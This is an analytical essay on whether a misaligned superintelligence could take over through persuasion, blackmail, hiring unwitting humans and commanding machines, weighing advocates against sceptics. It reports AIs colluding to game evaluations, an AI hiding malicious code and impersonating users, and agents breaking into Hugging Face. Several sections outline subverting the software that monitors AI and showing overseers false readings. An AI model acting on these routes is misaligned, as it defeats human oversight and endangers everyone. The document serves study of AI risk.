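# How a superintelligent AI might defeat human resistance by persuasion, blackmail and control of machines, and why sceptics are hard to convince

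## What the question is and what it takes for granted

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which an artificial intelligence gains lasting control over events against the will of humans, who can no longer reverse it. Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped invent the method of training AI systems on human feedback, described such a takeover in a public lecture in Toronto in November 2026. He said AI systems would "call the shots" as humans do today, and anyone who wanted to stop them, including the US president, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military (quoted in Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). The definition does not require mass death. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but he would regard a takeover as the end of human self-determination even if nobody did.

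The argument that a superintelligent AI could defeat human resistance has three steps. First, somebody builds a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task, including planning, science and dealing with people. Second, this AI is misaligned, meaning that its aims conflict with what its makers, or humanity, want. Third, it gets its way although people try to stop it. Asking how it could do so takes the first two steps for granted. The AI need not hate people to be hostile, since it is enough that they stand in the way of its aims. Some researchers doubt that anyone will build such a system soon, or ever. Others, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, see no reason why a clever machine should want power, since the human drive for dominance came from natural selection and not from intelligence as such.

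Granting both points still leaves open whether people could reliably beat a hostile superintelligence. If they could, misalignment would be an expensive engineering fault, but if they could not, nearly everything would depend on never building one. The answer also affects whether the AI would try to take over. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that the classic arguments for AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that the AI could take over very easily and by many different paths. Without that assumption, the AI faces a harder choice, because a failed attempt might get it shut down or retrained, and it might serve its own goals better by waiting, bargaining or behaving well.

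### A program without a body

A superintelligence would begin as software on computers that people own, power and can switch off. Katja Grace, in *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* (2014), called it an "ethereal resident of a computer somewhere" and asked how it could turn that position into command over a lot of physical resources. It would begin with no hard power, the ability to compel by physical force, as armies and police do. The definition of superintelligence covers only mental tasks and does not include command of soldiers.

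Writers on the subject often say the AI would need a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in power large enough to overcome all opposition combined. It might not need one, though, because its opponents would have to unite to use their combined strength, and governments, companies and publics have conflicting interests even in normal times.

Persuasion is changing what people believe, want or do through communication, honest or dishonest. When it works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, it is manipulation. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports an example Christiano gave in the same lecture series. If a government tried to shut an AI down, the AI could "recruit human allies" and spread so much confusion that a person on the street could not tell whether the trouble came from the AI or from a government or company abusing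 AI. Some of the people who then obstructed the shutdown would be acting in good faith.

Blackmail is demanding something under threat of revealing damaging information. An AI with access to a minister's private email might find evidence of an affair and threaten to publish it unless the minister delayed an order. Officials do leave such evidence. A commenter on Grace's post recalled that the FBI found out about the affair of David Petraeus, then director of the CIA, while investigating something else, because he had been careless with email.

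Control of machines means commanding equipment that computers already operate. Grace's example was a self-driving car that somebody takes over through the internet. A car has little military force, but she thought it might be useful as part of a larger scheme.

None of this requires new science, unlike the more exotic means of takeover. The best-known exotic story comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. In his story, which Grace quoted, the AI learns to design proteins, gets somebody to make them, and works its way up to machines built molecule by molecule, which can then build more or less anything. Sceptics (people who doubt that a takeover is likely or possible, whatever they think of AI's other dangers) find this kind of story the easiest to dismiss, because they can reject the nanotechnology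 and feel that they have rejected the takeover with it. Yet even Yudkowsky's AI relies on ordinary means at one point, when it has to find a person it can pay, blackmail or fool into doing some work for it.

One reader of Grace's post proposed a rule for separating ordinary means from magic. The AI may have every skill that any human has ever had, and may use those skills without error or fatigue in a great many places at once, but it may not do any single thing that a person could not plausibly do. Under this rule the AI can do the work of ten thousand brilliant physicists, each on a different problem, but it cannot be one super-physicist who discovers unknown laws of nature and gains new powers from them. The rule is a good one, but its inventor noticed a weakness. If an AI builds up a large, devoted, secret following, each step is something that plenty of people already know how to do.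 Yet the reader admitted that the plan as a whole still looked like nanotechnology under another name. Much of the disagreement about ordinary means is about whether a plan made up of plainly possible steps is itself possible.

### The request of 2014

Grace wrote her post for MIRI and published it on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people who worry about AI. She wanted step-by-step scenarios of how an AI could take over. She thought they would help people prepare, and that a concrete picture of doom would probably motivate people more than an abstract argument. Each scenario had to take an AI from an internet-connected computer to control of substantial physical resources or manufacturing. She asked contributors to use only technology that normal scientists would expect within fifteen years (by 2029), and to rely little on advanced nanotechnology and quantum computers.

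Many of the answers had the AI earn money by trading shares, doing freelance work online or building a huge business. Many had it recruit people with pay, friendship, a cause or a religion, or blackmail them. Others had it spread through badly secured computers until it controlled a large share of all computers, then take over drones, factory robots or weapons. In some answers the AI hardly had to fight, because people handed their resources over to AI systems to keep up with competitors who were doing the same, or came to depend completely on one system. Several contributors thought the AI should act slowly, over fifty years or more. A few used nanotechnology even though the question had excluded it.

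Many readers were unimpressed by the post. One called it a request for "scary stories" and wanted to know first what technology, hardware and motives to assume. Another wrote a parody set in 1920, in which an AI does arithmetic over the telephone, outcompetes every human clerk, ends up doing all the calculations for big companies and so takes over the world. Its serious point is that any sufficiently advanced product looks like a route to world power if only the villain has it, whereas in reality others would have it too.

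A third critic tried to quantify the task by defining taking over the world as capturing a quarter of its economic output. That is roughly like buying Apple, Exxon, Walmart, General Electric, Microsoft and IBM ten times over, every year. A superb trading program might earn a billion or two, which is about a thousandth of one per cent of world output. Other readers would not have accepted this definition. One held that an AI has taken over when it *could* turn the whole world's production to making paperclips, whether or not it does. Getting a paperclip subsidy through parliament would not count. This second test is closer to the definition of takeover at the head of this section, but it is harder to put a price on, because an AI that commands the people who run the factories does not need to buy the factories.

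The most probing challenge concerned the US National Security Agency, which had tens of thousands of capable staff, huge computing resources, legal backing and a stock of secret ways into other people's systems. The critic asked whether the NSA could take over the world by any of the proposed schemes and, if not, why the same scheme would work for an AI, which has to acquire all those things first. Defenders reasonably replied that an agency cannot multiply its workforce by seizing more computers, and that its staff will stray only so far from their official mission. They also said that it does not want to rule the world, so the fact that it hasn't done so is weak evidence that it can't. One defender added that the agency had run a vast surveillance operation that few outsiders suspected, so an enterprise of that size can stay hidden for a time. The critic still maintained that seizing Russia,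 for example, would mean a world war, and that intelligence does not make wars go away. Neither side settled the matter, and it is hard to see how they could have without working through a scheme in detail, which some contributors declined to do for fear of helping terrorists.

Even people at MIRI disagreed about whether to ask for stories of this kind. A staff member wrote that the organisation did not favour it, because such stories draw attention to vivid but unlikely cases and give people a false sense of understanding. The person who had asked Grace for the post replied that he personally wanted the list.

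### The public argument of autumn 2026

Twelve years later the same argument was general news. In early September 2026, after three years doing research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, Jacob Coxon resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He thought the risk from current models was low, but feared a superintelligence that emerges when AI systems improve themselves.

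On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg pushed back. The investor and former Trump official David Sacks wrote that if the companies did not slow down voluntarily, their call for a slowdown would prove to have been an attempt to capture the regulators.

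Amodei had warned that rogue AI agents might take over the entire internet in as little as six months. Claims Journal's *AI Doomsday Scenarios Researchers Say Could Put Humanity at Risk* (2026), a reprint of a survey that the Associated Press first ran on 23 September, describes this scenario as a network of hijacked computers that might do billions of dollars of damage. That would be a disaster, but it would not be a takeover in the sense used above if people could clean up the machines and carry on.

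The survey also covered nuclear war, engineered disease and the "runaway" AI that turns the Earth into paper clip factories, a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. For the nuclear and biological cases it drew on a report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The report gives limited support to fears of an AI acting alone. RAND's researchers concluded that AI could not currently cause nuclear weapons to be used, because of safeguards in the command systems, though this might change if AI became part of the decision-making chain. In their biological scenario, humans carried out the attack. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on extreme risks, told the reporters that the doomsday arguments were science fiction and appealed to "a certain childish style of thinking". Coxon conceded that he needed to get better at explaining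 exactly how AI would end humanity, and wrote that it was "very difficult to convey specific scenarios".

Then came Christiano's lectures, on 9 to 11 November. He had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September, and he opened with what he called his most important sentence: there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Pressed for a figure, he said "something like a coin flip" if development went on as fast as possible, Wells reports. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, got more numbers out of him a week later. Without a slowdown he saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, and he placed the risk of takeover over that year nearer to 10% than to 1%. (Three years from November 2026 is also when the fifteen years in Grace's brief run out.)

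These estimates are the judgements of well-informed people, not calculations from data. They do not all measure the same thing, since Hubinger spoke of everyone dying and Christiano of losing control. But Christiano's 50% estimate shows how much the probability of takeover depends on whether an AI could win. If a takeover requires that a superintelligence arrives, that it is hostile and makes the attempt, and that it then wins, its probability is the product of the probabilities of those three steps, each conditional on the earlier ones. That product can reach 50% only if each probability is at least 50%. So anyone who shares Christiano's estimate and thinks of takeover this way must give a hostile superintelligence at least an even chance of beating us. A sceptic who fully accepts the first two steps but gives the AI a 1% chance of winning would put the probability of takeover at 1%.

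### Where the two sides part

Much of the distance between a half and a hundredth comes down to people, machines, time and evidence.

Part of the disagreement is over whether an AI could persuade or blackmail enough people, and the right ones. One of Grace's critics thought humans were so specialised in reading and manipulating one another that a machine might never do it better. Other readers replied, in effect, that the AI could pick out people who were gullible, in debt or lonely.

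Machines are easier to break than to run. The Stuxnet computer worm reportedly ruined a fifth of Iran's nuclear centrifuges, but it did not let its makers run the country's nuclear programme for their own ends. An AI that did without people would also need something to keep the power stations and chip factories going.

An AI that moves fast reveals itself, but one that hides for decades runs a small risk of discovery every year and may meet rival AIs. We can only guess whether defenders would notice soon enough and agree on what to do until we look at how they have handled less capable intruders.

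It is also unclear what would count as evidence. A believer can answer nearly every objection by saying that a superintelligence would think of something we haven't. In 2014 one exasperated commenter called this a "fully general counterargument". He had a point, since an answer that fits every objection doesn't help us judge any of them, though it may still be true.

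## The case that ordinary means would be enough

Some people who think a hostile superintelligence would win are content to leave the method open. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider the risk unacceptable even if nobody can identify a specific path to power. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term risks of AI, takes a more helpful line. If something is likely to happen, he thinks, it shouldn't be very hard to come up with rough outlines of how it could. Taken together, the outlines that he and others have produced amount to an argument with five premises and a conclusion:

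1. Whoever can run one such AI can run a great many copies of it, and the copies think faster than people.
2. Each copy is at least as good as the best humans at the skills that matter, such as planning, hacking, research and negotiation.
3. An AI can get money online, and can use it to hire people who don't know whom they are working for.
4. Some people who hold power will help the AI if it wins them over, and others will if it threatens them.
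5. Companies, governments and armies will come to depend on AI, because those that hold back fall behind.
6. So, in time, the AI will have hard power, and nobody will be able to make it stop.

A sceptic has to rule out two ways an AI could gain power. It could buy, recruit and threaten its way there, or people could voluntarily hand over their factories and armies because AI runs them better, in which case the AI would hardly need money or recruits.

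### Numbers, speed and money

Holden Karnofsky thinks that AIs no cleverer than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. He co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and now works on safety policy at Anthropic, according to Clearer Thinking. Suppose it takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to train the first AI that can do anything a person can do from a computer, and 10¹⁴ operations per second to run it. The computing used for training could then run the AI for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. It could also run 300 million copies for a year each, which is about 6% of the number of working-age people on Earth. Karnofsky asks how we would feel about a fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who were trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet.

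Both of his inputs are guesses. One reader also objected that a developer who had spent its whole budget on training would have no money left to run copies. Karnofsky replied that people who had paid for a speculative project would pay again once it had worked, which seems right. It is less clear that the copies would all work towards the same goal. He claims only a reasonable chance of this, since AIs trained in similar ways may have similar aims. There is now some evidence of AIs helping one another against their makers' wishes. In *Ryan Greenblatt*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview with the chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research, the host recounts a disclosure by OpenAI. Between late May and early July, AIs inside the company had hacked a system that distributes software packages and used it to leave each other notes on how to do well in evaluations. This was far short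 of a rebellion, but nobody had told the AIs to cooperate, and the staff took about a month to notice.

MIRI's *The Problem* asks us to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who never sleep and think ten thousand times faster than we do, which gives them two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI expects such a nation to beat us through better technology, as a modern army would beat one from the eleventh century, though it concedes that experiments would not speed up as much as thought. The argument applies only partly to ordinary means. Fast thinking would let the AI prepare each message with great care, but it would still have to wait for people to reply. In dealing with people, the ability to hold a million conversations at once would help it more than speed.

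Shulman's example of how an AI could get money is North Korea, whose hackers steal cryptocurrency although they are far less capable than those of the United States or China. His interviewer objected that somebody has to walk into a bank and open the account. Shulman conceded that even tens of billions of stolen dollars would not pay for a national army, but they would be enough to pay people to run errands. The AI could contact these people electronically and hire them under false pretences, and some could be criminals who don't ask questions. Karnofsky adds that human allies could rent buildings and servers in their own names. The AI's headquarters would then belong on paper to an ordinary business, so the authorities would have little reason to raid it.

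### People who can be won over or pressed

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that where a few people hold most of the power, an AI need only influence those few, because they direct everybody below them. In their example, an AI offers a dictator new technology or some political advantage, and in return he furthers its aims, perhaps by building more data centres, relaxing the rules on AI or pushing ahead with robotics. He might want all of this anyway, so he need not feel that he is betraying anyone, and few people around him could overrule him.

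Recruiting people is risky because anyone who refuses may report the approach. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the AI could spend a long time building trust before asking for anything, and might then only nudge someone who was already hesitating between two options. An official nudged in this way would have nothing to report. If friendliness fails, hacking can supply money or blackmail material. Bengio and colleagues also compare the AI's advantage to that of an intelligent adult over a child, which is vivid but rather assumes the point at issue. Adults can talk children into things partly because children depend on them and know very little, and it takes experiments to find out whether an AI could outdo the best human persuaders by a similar margin.

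Patel's 2023 interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* discusses a version of the dictator's bargain in which the AI deals with whole countries. Suppose the United States and its allies are ahead in AI. A misaligned system that has escaped its makers' control could approach a country that is behind, or an isolated one like North Korea, and offer to help it catch up in return for workers, buildings and servers. Patel doubted that any government would be stupid enough to accept. Shulman replied that a government would know that others might accept if it refused, and that the AI could hand over something of obvious value first. Some of what the AI said might be true, for instance that it bore people no ill will and could treat its partners well at little loss to itself.

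Shulman then adds threats. An AI that has broken into enough phones and computers knows where a leader is at any moment, and with some hired criminals it could credibly threaten that leader's life. Above all, it could threaten whole populations with an engineered disease. This goes beyond ordinary means, as do Bengio and colleagues when they mention biological weapons as one way the AI might complete its victory. In Shulman's account, the weapon protects the AI while people know it is hostile and could still bomb its data centres. A case based only on persuasion, blackmail and machines needs some other protection for that period, most obviously secrecy, or else a human army willing to defend the AI.

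Shulman accepts that people strongly resist persuasion, and says that none of these tools is a "magic weapon". He thinks of them as a portfolio.

### How the means support one another

Persuasion, blackmail and control of machines are more effective together than separately, because one can make up for the failure of another. An AI that wants access to a company's systems might first befriend one of the technicians. If he refuses to help, it can search his email for something damaging to use against him. If he gives in, the AI gains access to the company's machines, which hold the correspondence of a thousand other people and the means to pay some of them, making the next person a little easier to approach.

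Greenblatt describes a clumsy real attempt of this kind. An AI went beyond the limits of a test of its hacking skills and offered a public software project a repair with malicious code hidden in it. The maintainer spotted the code and refused. The AI then opened a second account, posed as another user and insisted that the repair was harmless and badly needed. The maintainer refused again. The case shows that an AI can think of combining persuasion with hacking, but not that it can make the combination work on somebody who is paying attention.

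MIRI also argues that a superintelligence could prepare many takeover attempts at once and would need only one to succeed. If ten schemes each had a one-in-ten chance of working, and the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be about 65%. The outcomes wouldn't be independent, though, because a scheme that failed in public would warn everybody, and the AI might never get to try the others. The calculation applies only to schemes that fail quietly, so the AI's chances depend a good deal on how many failures would stay hidden.

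### When people hand over control themselves

An AI may not need to steal money or recruit a secret army of helpers, because its employers may willingly give it more authority. Ngo and colleagues describe a slower route, in which AIs start out as personal assistants. Users grow attached to the assistants, which feed them slanted information. People delegate more and more decisions to the AIs, including how to design the next generation of AI, until the assistants are in effect running large corporations.

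Competition adds to the pressure to automate, because a country that leaves AI out of its armed forces may find itself helpless against one that doesn't. Governments that distrust each other could therefore each approve a vast build-up of robots while knowing that it was dangerous. The robots in the scenario *AI 2027* come about in roughly this way. If hostile AIs already controlled the software by then, Shulman says, the takeover might consist of no more than somebody giving an order to a largely automated military and finding that nothing happens. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, writes that when every country relies on a fully automated military, it would be "trivial" for AI systems to take over if they wanted to.

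### A deliberately dull scenario

One scenario tries to show how an AI could take over without any wonder weapons. It begins inside an AI company that uses an AI adviser to allocate its computers and decide how to train its models. The staff don't understand the adviser very well, but its excellent advice keeps them ahead of their competitors, so it has little trouble persuading them to keep it secret.

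Meanwhile the adviser breaks into the systems of competitors at home and abroad and installs copies of itself in their best models. People believe there are several rival AIs, but there is only one. A company that gets scared and switches its system off drops out of the race.

The AI then persuades one of the companies to let it build useful robots and drones. They are profitable and impressive, and within a few years the United States, China and Russia all use them in their industries and armed forces. The AI may stir up a war so that nobody dares to slow down. People keep monitoring everything, but the AI controls what they see on their screens, much as Stuxnet showed Iranian technicians false readings. Once machines can run the economy without human labour, the AI has won. It can then kill people or lock them up in many ways, which the scenario treats as a detail. The process is slow and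 could take twenty years.

The AI uses persuasion early in this scenario, when it is asking for things that people already want, and it hardly uses blackmail. The break-in at the competitors looks like the weakest step, because several companies with good security, in countries that spy on each other, all have to miss the same intruder for years. The scenario's reply is that the rival AIs might have similar aims anyway, or might strike a deal with each other, but this replaces a feat of hacking with an assumption about what AIs would want.

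An AI has good reason to begin with the company that built it. Shulman points out that every tool for keeping an AI in check is software, from the programs that train it to those that inspect it and limit what it may do. If the AI gets control of the computers that run these programs, the checks will still show no problem. He thinks humans could lose at this point without knowing it, long before any robot disobeys an order.

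On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt described how an AI might start towards a takeover without any grand ambition. Training rewards AIs for high scores, which they sometimes get by cheating. The company penalises the cheating it catches but unwittingly rewards the rest. If it then gave a team of AIs the job of developing a better model, it would be easier for them to fake the work and take control of the company so that nobody could mark them down. Patel, the interviewer, could see how this would lead to a string of corporate scandals, but not to a takeover. Greenblatt answered that companies would protect the easy targets, and that the remaining AIs might be those that planned further ahead. If one of them tried to take over, others might see an opportunity and join in. He presents this as one possibility, and can also imagine companies ending up with AIs that honestly try to help.

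### What people have done before

Humans have done much of this before. Bernard Madoff sent his investors invented returns for more than fifteen years, and regulators who looked into his business several times missed the fraud. He was caught only when the money ran short in 2008. The AI adviser's false reports could, if anything, go undetected for longer, because a fraud like Madoff's produces nothing and must eventually collapse, whereas the adviser would be delivering real advances. Patel gives the example of Lyndon Johnson, who for decades convinced Southern segregationists that he was on their side and then, as president, signed the Civil Rights Act. Shrewd people can evidently spend years promoting someone whose aims are opposed to theirs. But Johnson was seeking an existing office, and once he held it, soldiers and officials obeyed him as a matter of course, which no AI could count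 on.

Coups come closer to the seizure of hard power. In Libya in 1969, about seventy officers and enlisted men, most of them from the signals corps, overthrew the monarchy within hours. The rest of the army went along with them, so they did not have to defeat it. In Spain in 1981, some two hundred armed civil guards stormed the parliament and took the deputies hostage. The coup failed after the king appeared on television in uniform and told the army to stay loyal. A coup depends on who other armed people believe is winning. An AI that controlled communications might be very good at shaping that belief, but it would also have to be or find a leader whom soldiers would follow.

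Shulman's example of conquest by a small force is the Spanish in Mexico. Their weapons won them local battles, but the Aztecs outnumbered them and would have overwhelmed them if the Spanish had fought alone. The Spanish won because peoples who hated Aztec rule joined them and made up the great majority of the army that brought down the empire. Afterwards the Spanish gradually subjugated these allies too. Patel adds the East India Company, which played Indian kingdoms off against one another. These are the best precedents for the case, because in both a small outside power got divided people to do most of the fighting for it.

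These historical precedents are still weaker evidence than they look. Smallpox, which the Spanish had not planned, killed a great many of Mexico's defenders. We also remember the expeditions that worked more than failures like that of Pánfilo de Narváez, who marched into Florida in 1528 with some three hundred men, of whom four lived to reach Mexico. The conquerors who did succeed wanted subjects, and both Cortés and the East India Company lived off the labour and taxes of the people they ruled. History offers no guide to the last stage of the dull scenario, because no conqueror has ever been able to replace the whole working population with something else.

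### An AI that needs people and an AI that does not

An early AI, perhaps not far above human level, would depend on people. Bengio and colleagues write that a rogue AI would need human industry for its energy and hardware until robots are as dexterous and as common as people. It could not kill everyone, and it would have to keep many people working and fairly content. Waiting would seem wiser, but it might have to act early because it knows its makers are about to replace it or fears that somebody will find it out. Shulman adds that later AIs might act before it does.

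An AI in this position needs helpers, though perhaps not many. Shulman thinks it could make a few allies formidable by helping them find and hit targets better. He recalls that in the opening phases of the two Iraq wars the United States, with its smarter weapons, inflicted roughly a hundred casualties for each one it suffered. Patel objects that the Taliban outlasted the same army with decades-old rifles. Shulman replies that the world's phones have enough cameras and microphones to watch everybody, and that an AI would have enough attention to do the watching and none of the scruples that held the Americans back. He may well be right about an occupation, but his reply assumes that a government has already surrendered to the AI, and doesn't explain how the AI would bring that about.

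A later AI would not need people at all. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes watching for a population of AIs that could survive and grow indefinitely without humans, and thinks it plausible within five to ten years. Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about this almost completely in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*. Lee believes it may never happen, and they argue about such things as the shortcomings of today's humanoid robots and the practical know-how that workers have never written down. If an AI did reach this stage, blackmail and recruitment would no longer matter, because people would have lost their last means of pressure, which is to stop working.

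The two versions need different evidence, and it is easy to confuse them by assuming that the early AI has the later one's robots. The earlier version seems to matter more for now, because Christiano's warning was about the next three years, while Cotra's range for self-sufficient AI begins at five. If both are roughly right, the first AI to make a serious attempt would still need people to keep its power stations running.

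## The case that people and institutions would hold out

If an AI still needed people to run its power stations, people would also still be running the armies, ports and courts. Many sceptics think this control would be enough to stop the AI from getting its way, though they generally don't think AI is weak. Jake Steckler, a former company commander in the US military, is seriously worried about AI agents that escape from tests and break into companies, and the physicist Shahin Kaveh has always assumed that a machine could outthink the smartest people. Both doubt that superior intelligence would be enough for an AI to rule people.

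### Beating an army

Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, assumes for the sake of argument that the AI has hostile aims and asks how it would get hard power. He sees three ways, which it could combine. It could take control of weapons that armed forces already own. It could build its own weapons, in automated factories or by persuading people to make them. Or it could keep armies from fighting, by threatening or winning over the leaders who give the orders, or by controlling something so dangerous, such as America's nuclear arsenal, that nobody dares to resist.

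All of these run into obstacles, though he admits that no single obstacle is insurmountable. He thinks this misleads people into dismissing them all, because each one alone looks like something a superintelligence would find a way round. But the AI has to get round enough of them together, and he calls the low odds of doing so "compounding unlikelihood".

Most existing weapons are offline, locked away and useless without a crew, so the armed forces would first have to replace them with something an AI could operate. In takeover stories, fear of a rival usually pushes the military into doing this very quickly. Steckler doubts it would move that fast, because its nuclear command system still had eight-inch floppy disks in 2019. The change would take a long time, and meanwhile the world would become more alert to the risks.

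Getting armies not to fight is difficult too, because soldiers have to obey the order to stand down. Bengio and colleagues suggested that an AI need only influence the few people at the top. Japan's surrender in August 1945 shows that this can work under some conditions. The night before the emperor's surrender message aired, a group of officers occupied the palace grounds and searched for the recording so that they could stop the broadcast. They failed, and millions of soldiers laid down their arms on his order. But those soldiers revered the emperor, and their country was already in ruins. A president who told an undefeated army to submit to a computer program could not rely on similar reverence or on the pressure of a lost war.

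Steckler's argument is more convincing about the next few years than about the next few decades. Armies change slowly in peacetime, but Ukraine went from buying hobby drones in 2022 to building more than a million drones in 2024. In the dull scenario, the AI has twenty years, and the armed forces buy its robots because the robots are good. Delay helps the defenders only if something alarms them in the meantime.

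### The world is not a chessboard

Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, complains that people who write extinction scenarios spend tens of thousands of words on computer science but only two or three vague paragraphs on how everyone dies. He suspects they treat the physical world as a computer that somebody could hack. Nobody can copy a steelworks a million times in an afternoon, as an intruder can copy a program. To build a civilisation of machines, the AI would have to move enormous quantities of material around the world. To attack everywhere at once, it would have to prepare everywhere without being caught.

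Writers on AI safety sometimes compare the AI to a chess program, since you can be sure that a good one will beat you even if you don't know how. Kaveh thinks this comparison badly underestimates friction, the ordinary difficulties that disrupt plans. A chess player sees the whole board, the pieces never break down, and nothing happens except the two players' moves. A grandmaster who started with only a king and pawns would still lose to a competent amateur with a full set, and an AI that begins as a program on somebody else's computer would also start with very few resources.

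His main target is a scenario in which a superintelligence called Consensus-1 kills humanity in 2030 because people are in the way of its factories and solar panels. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) presented this in *AI 2027* as one of two endings and one of many possible futures, so the general claim could still be true even if the story is wrong. But they also called the scenario their best guess, so it is a fair target.

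Friction matters most to an AI that wants to do without people by 2030. An AI that wanted only control could leave miners and drivers in their jobs, and they would keep working for wages. Much of what Kaveh says about extinction could therefore be right even if a takeover were quite feasible.

*A critique of AI takeover scenarios* argues that much of the discussion of takeover is highly superficial and ignores practical difficulties. Governments can freeze an AI's money once they know whose it is, and they could blockade any territory it held. Vladimir Putin commands a large army and a nuclear arsenal, but he has still not been able to impose his will on Ukraine. These are good reasons to doubt that an AI could rule openly while strong states opposed it. They are weaker against an AI that works through other people's governments and companies, because nobody would know what to freeze or blockade.

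### Too small a cast

Timothy B. Lee objects that AI takeover stories resemble film plots. In *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots* (Understanding AI, 2024), he uses the example of *The Imitation Game*, in which Alan Turing and a handful of mathematicians design, build and run the machine that breaks the German codes. In reality, thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park, hundreds built the machines at several factories, and hundreds of women operated them. Lee thinks takeover stories leave out most of the characters in the same way, with a single AI making a great breakthrough and then acting while the rest of the world does nothing.

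He doubts the breakthrough because AI already helps to build AI, and the change has been gradual. He counted more than thirty places where Meta had used its own models to prepare training data for Llama 3.1, yet the number of people credited rose from about 170 for Llama 2 to 736 for Llama 3.1. He also doubts there would be only one AI, because a company that has trained a powerful model will want to run many copies for many customers. The best chess program will beat any human, but a human using another strong program has a much fairer fight against it.

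Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes a similar point in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). In the AI 2027 scenario, the leading AI gains almost godlike powers, while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly the same. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, expects people to fight back with many tools, including "comparably powerful, human-aligned AIs".

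The sceptics' argument that defenders would have AIs of their own seems to merit the most attention, because progress in AI strengthens the defenders too. But it works only if the defenders' AIs are on their side. If similar training has given those AIs aims similar to a rogue AI's, someone who asks her assistant how to stop the rogue AI may get advice intended to help it.

Events have also undermined some of Lee's assumptions. He expected each copy to work separately for its own customer, but the AIs inside OpenAI that left one another notes cooperated without being told to. He imagined a science assistant that suggests breaking into another company's data centre to finish an experiment sooner, and saw no reason anyone would give it the power to do so. But in 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took information from its database.

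Lee's other safeguard is that people will keep making the big decisions, just as a passenger in a self-driving car still picks the destination. One of his readers replied that competition would in practice force companies and armies to follow their AI advisers' recommendations, as happens to the company in the dull scenario.

### The people behind the machines

Other sceptics worry more about people than about AI itself. Hiltzik (2026), in *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*, draws a different lesson from the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that would have prevented it, to see what would happen. He concludes that whatever an AI does results from what some human did or neglected to do, so we should worry about the humans. Franzen thinks that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it, and is more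 afraid of people who use AI to oppress and kill one another. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, objects instead that constant talk of the end of the world has made things worse when AI is already doing harm.

Some of that harm is on the battlefield. Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026) is an interview with Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University who wants a ban on autonomous weapons. It begins with a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Ukraine after finding its own way to the propane tanks at a filling station. Sparrow isn't sure the drone was fully autonomous, because people chose the filling station and launched the drone towards it. But he expects armies to hand more and more decisions about targets to machines unless people band together to stop it.

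One can accept nearly all of these arguments and still fear a takeover. Franzen's hope that a clever AI would value us is a reason to think it would not be misaligned, but it has no bearing on whether a misaligned AI would win. Hiltzik is right that people removed the safeguards, but an AI is still loose if somebody's negligence let it out. Sparrow's forecast about weapons, if anything, supports the premise that armies will come to depend on AI.

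Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that a small group, or even one person, could use AIs that surpass the top human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons development to seize power, even in an established democracy. Someone who plans a coup today needs many people to cooperate, and any of them may refuse. An AI workforce loyal only to its leader would not refuse, and some AIs might have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. Most of these abilities would be just as useful to an AI acting for itself. A human leader adds an office or a name that people are used to obeying, and may realise too late that the AI was using him. So if Forethought is right, the obstacles sceptics point to give much less protection against an AI with a powerful human partner than against an AI on its own.

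### Multiplying the steps

In 2017 Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, wrote in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* that every doomsday scenario depends on a long chain of ifs, and that we would be safe if any one of them failed. He added that no prediction of an apocalypse has ever come true, but this is weak evidence, because he would probably not have been alive to write the column if one had. He quoted the engineer Alan Winfield, who in 2014 had listed five ifs, from building an AI equal to a human to failing to pull the plug, and judged the risk "not impossible" but "improbable". Four of Winfield's ifs are about whether a dangerous superintelligence would exist, and only the last is about who would win. Steckler in effect divides that last if into several more.

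Suppose a takeover takes six steps: the AI must escape notice, raise money, recruit helpers, gain control of a company, get its machines into the armed forces, and stay in control once people find out. If each step has a 50% chance and the steps are independent, the chance that all six succeed is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%.

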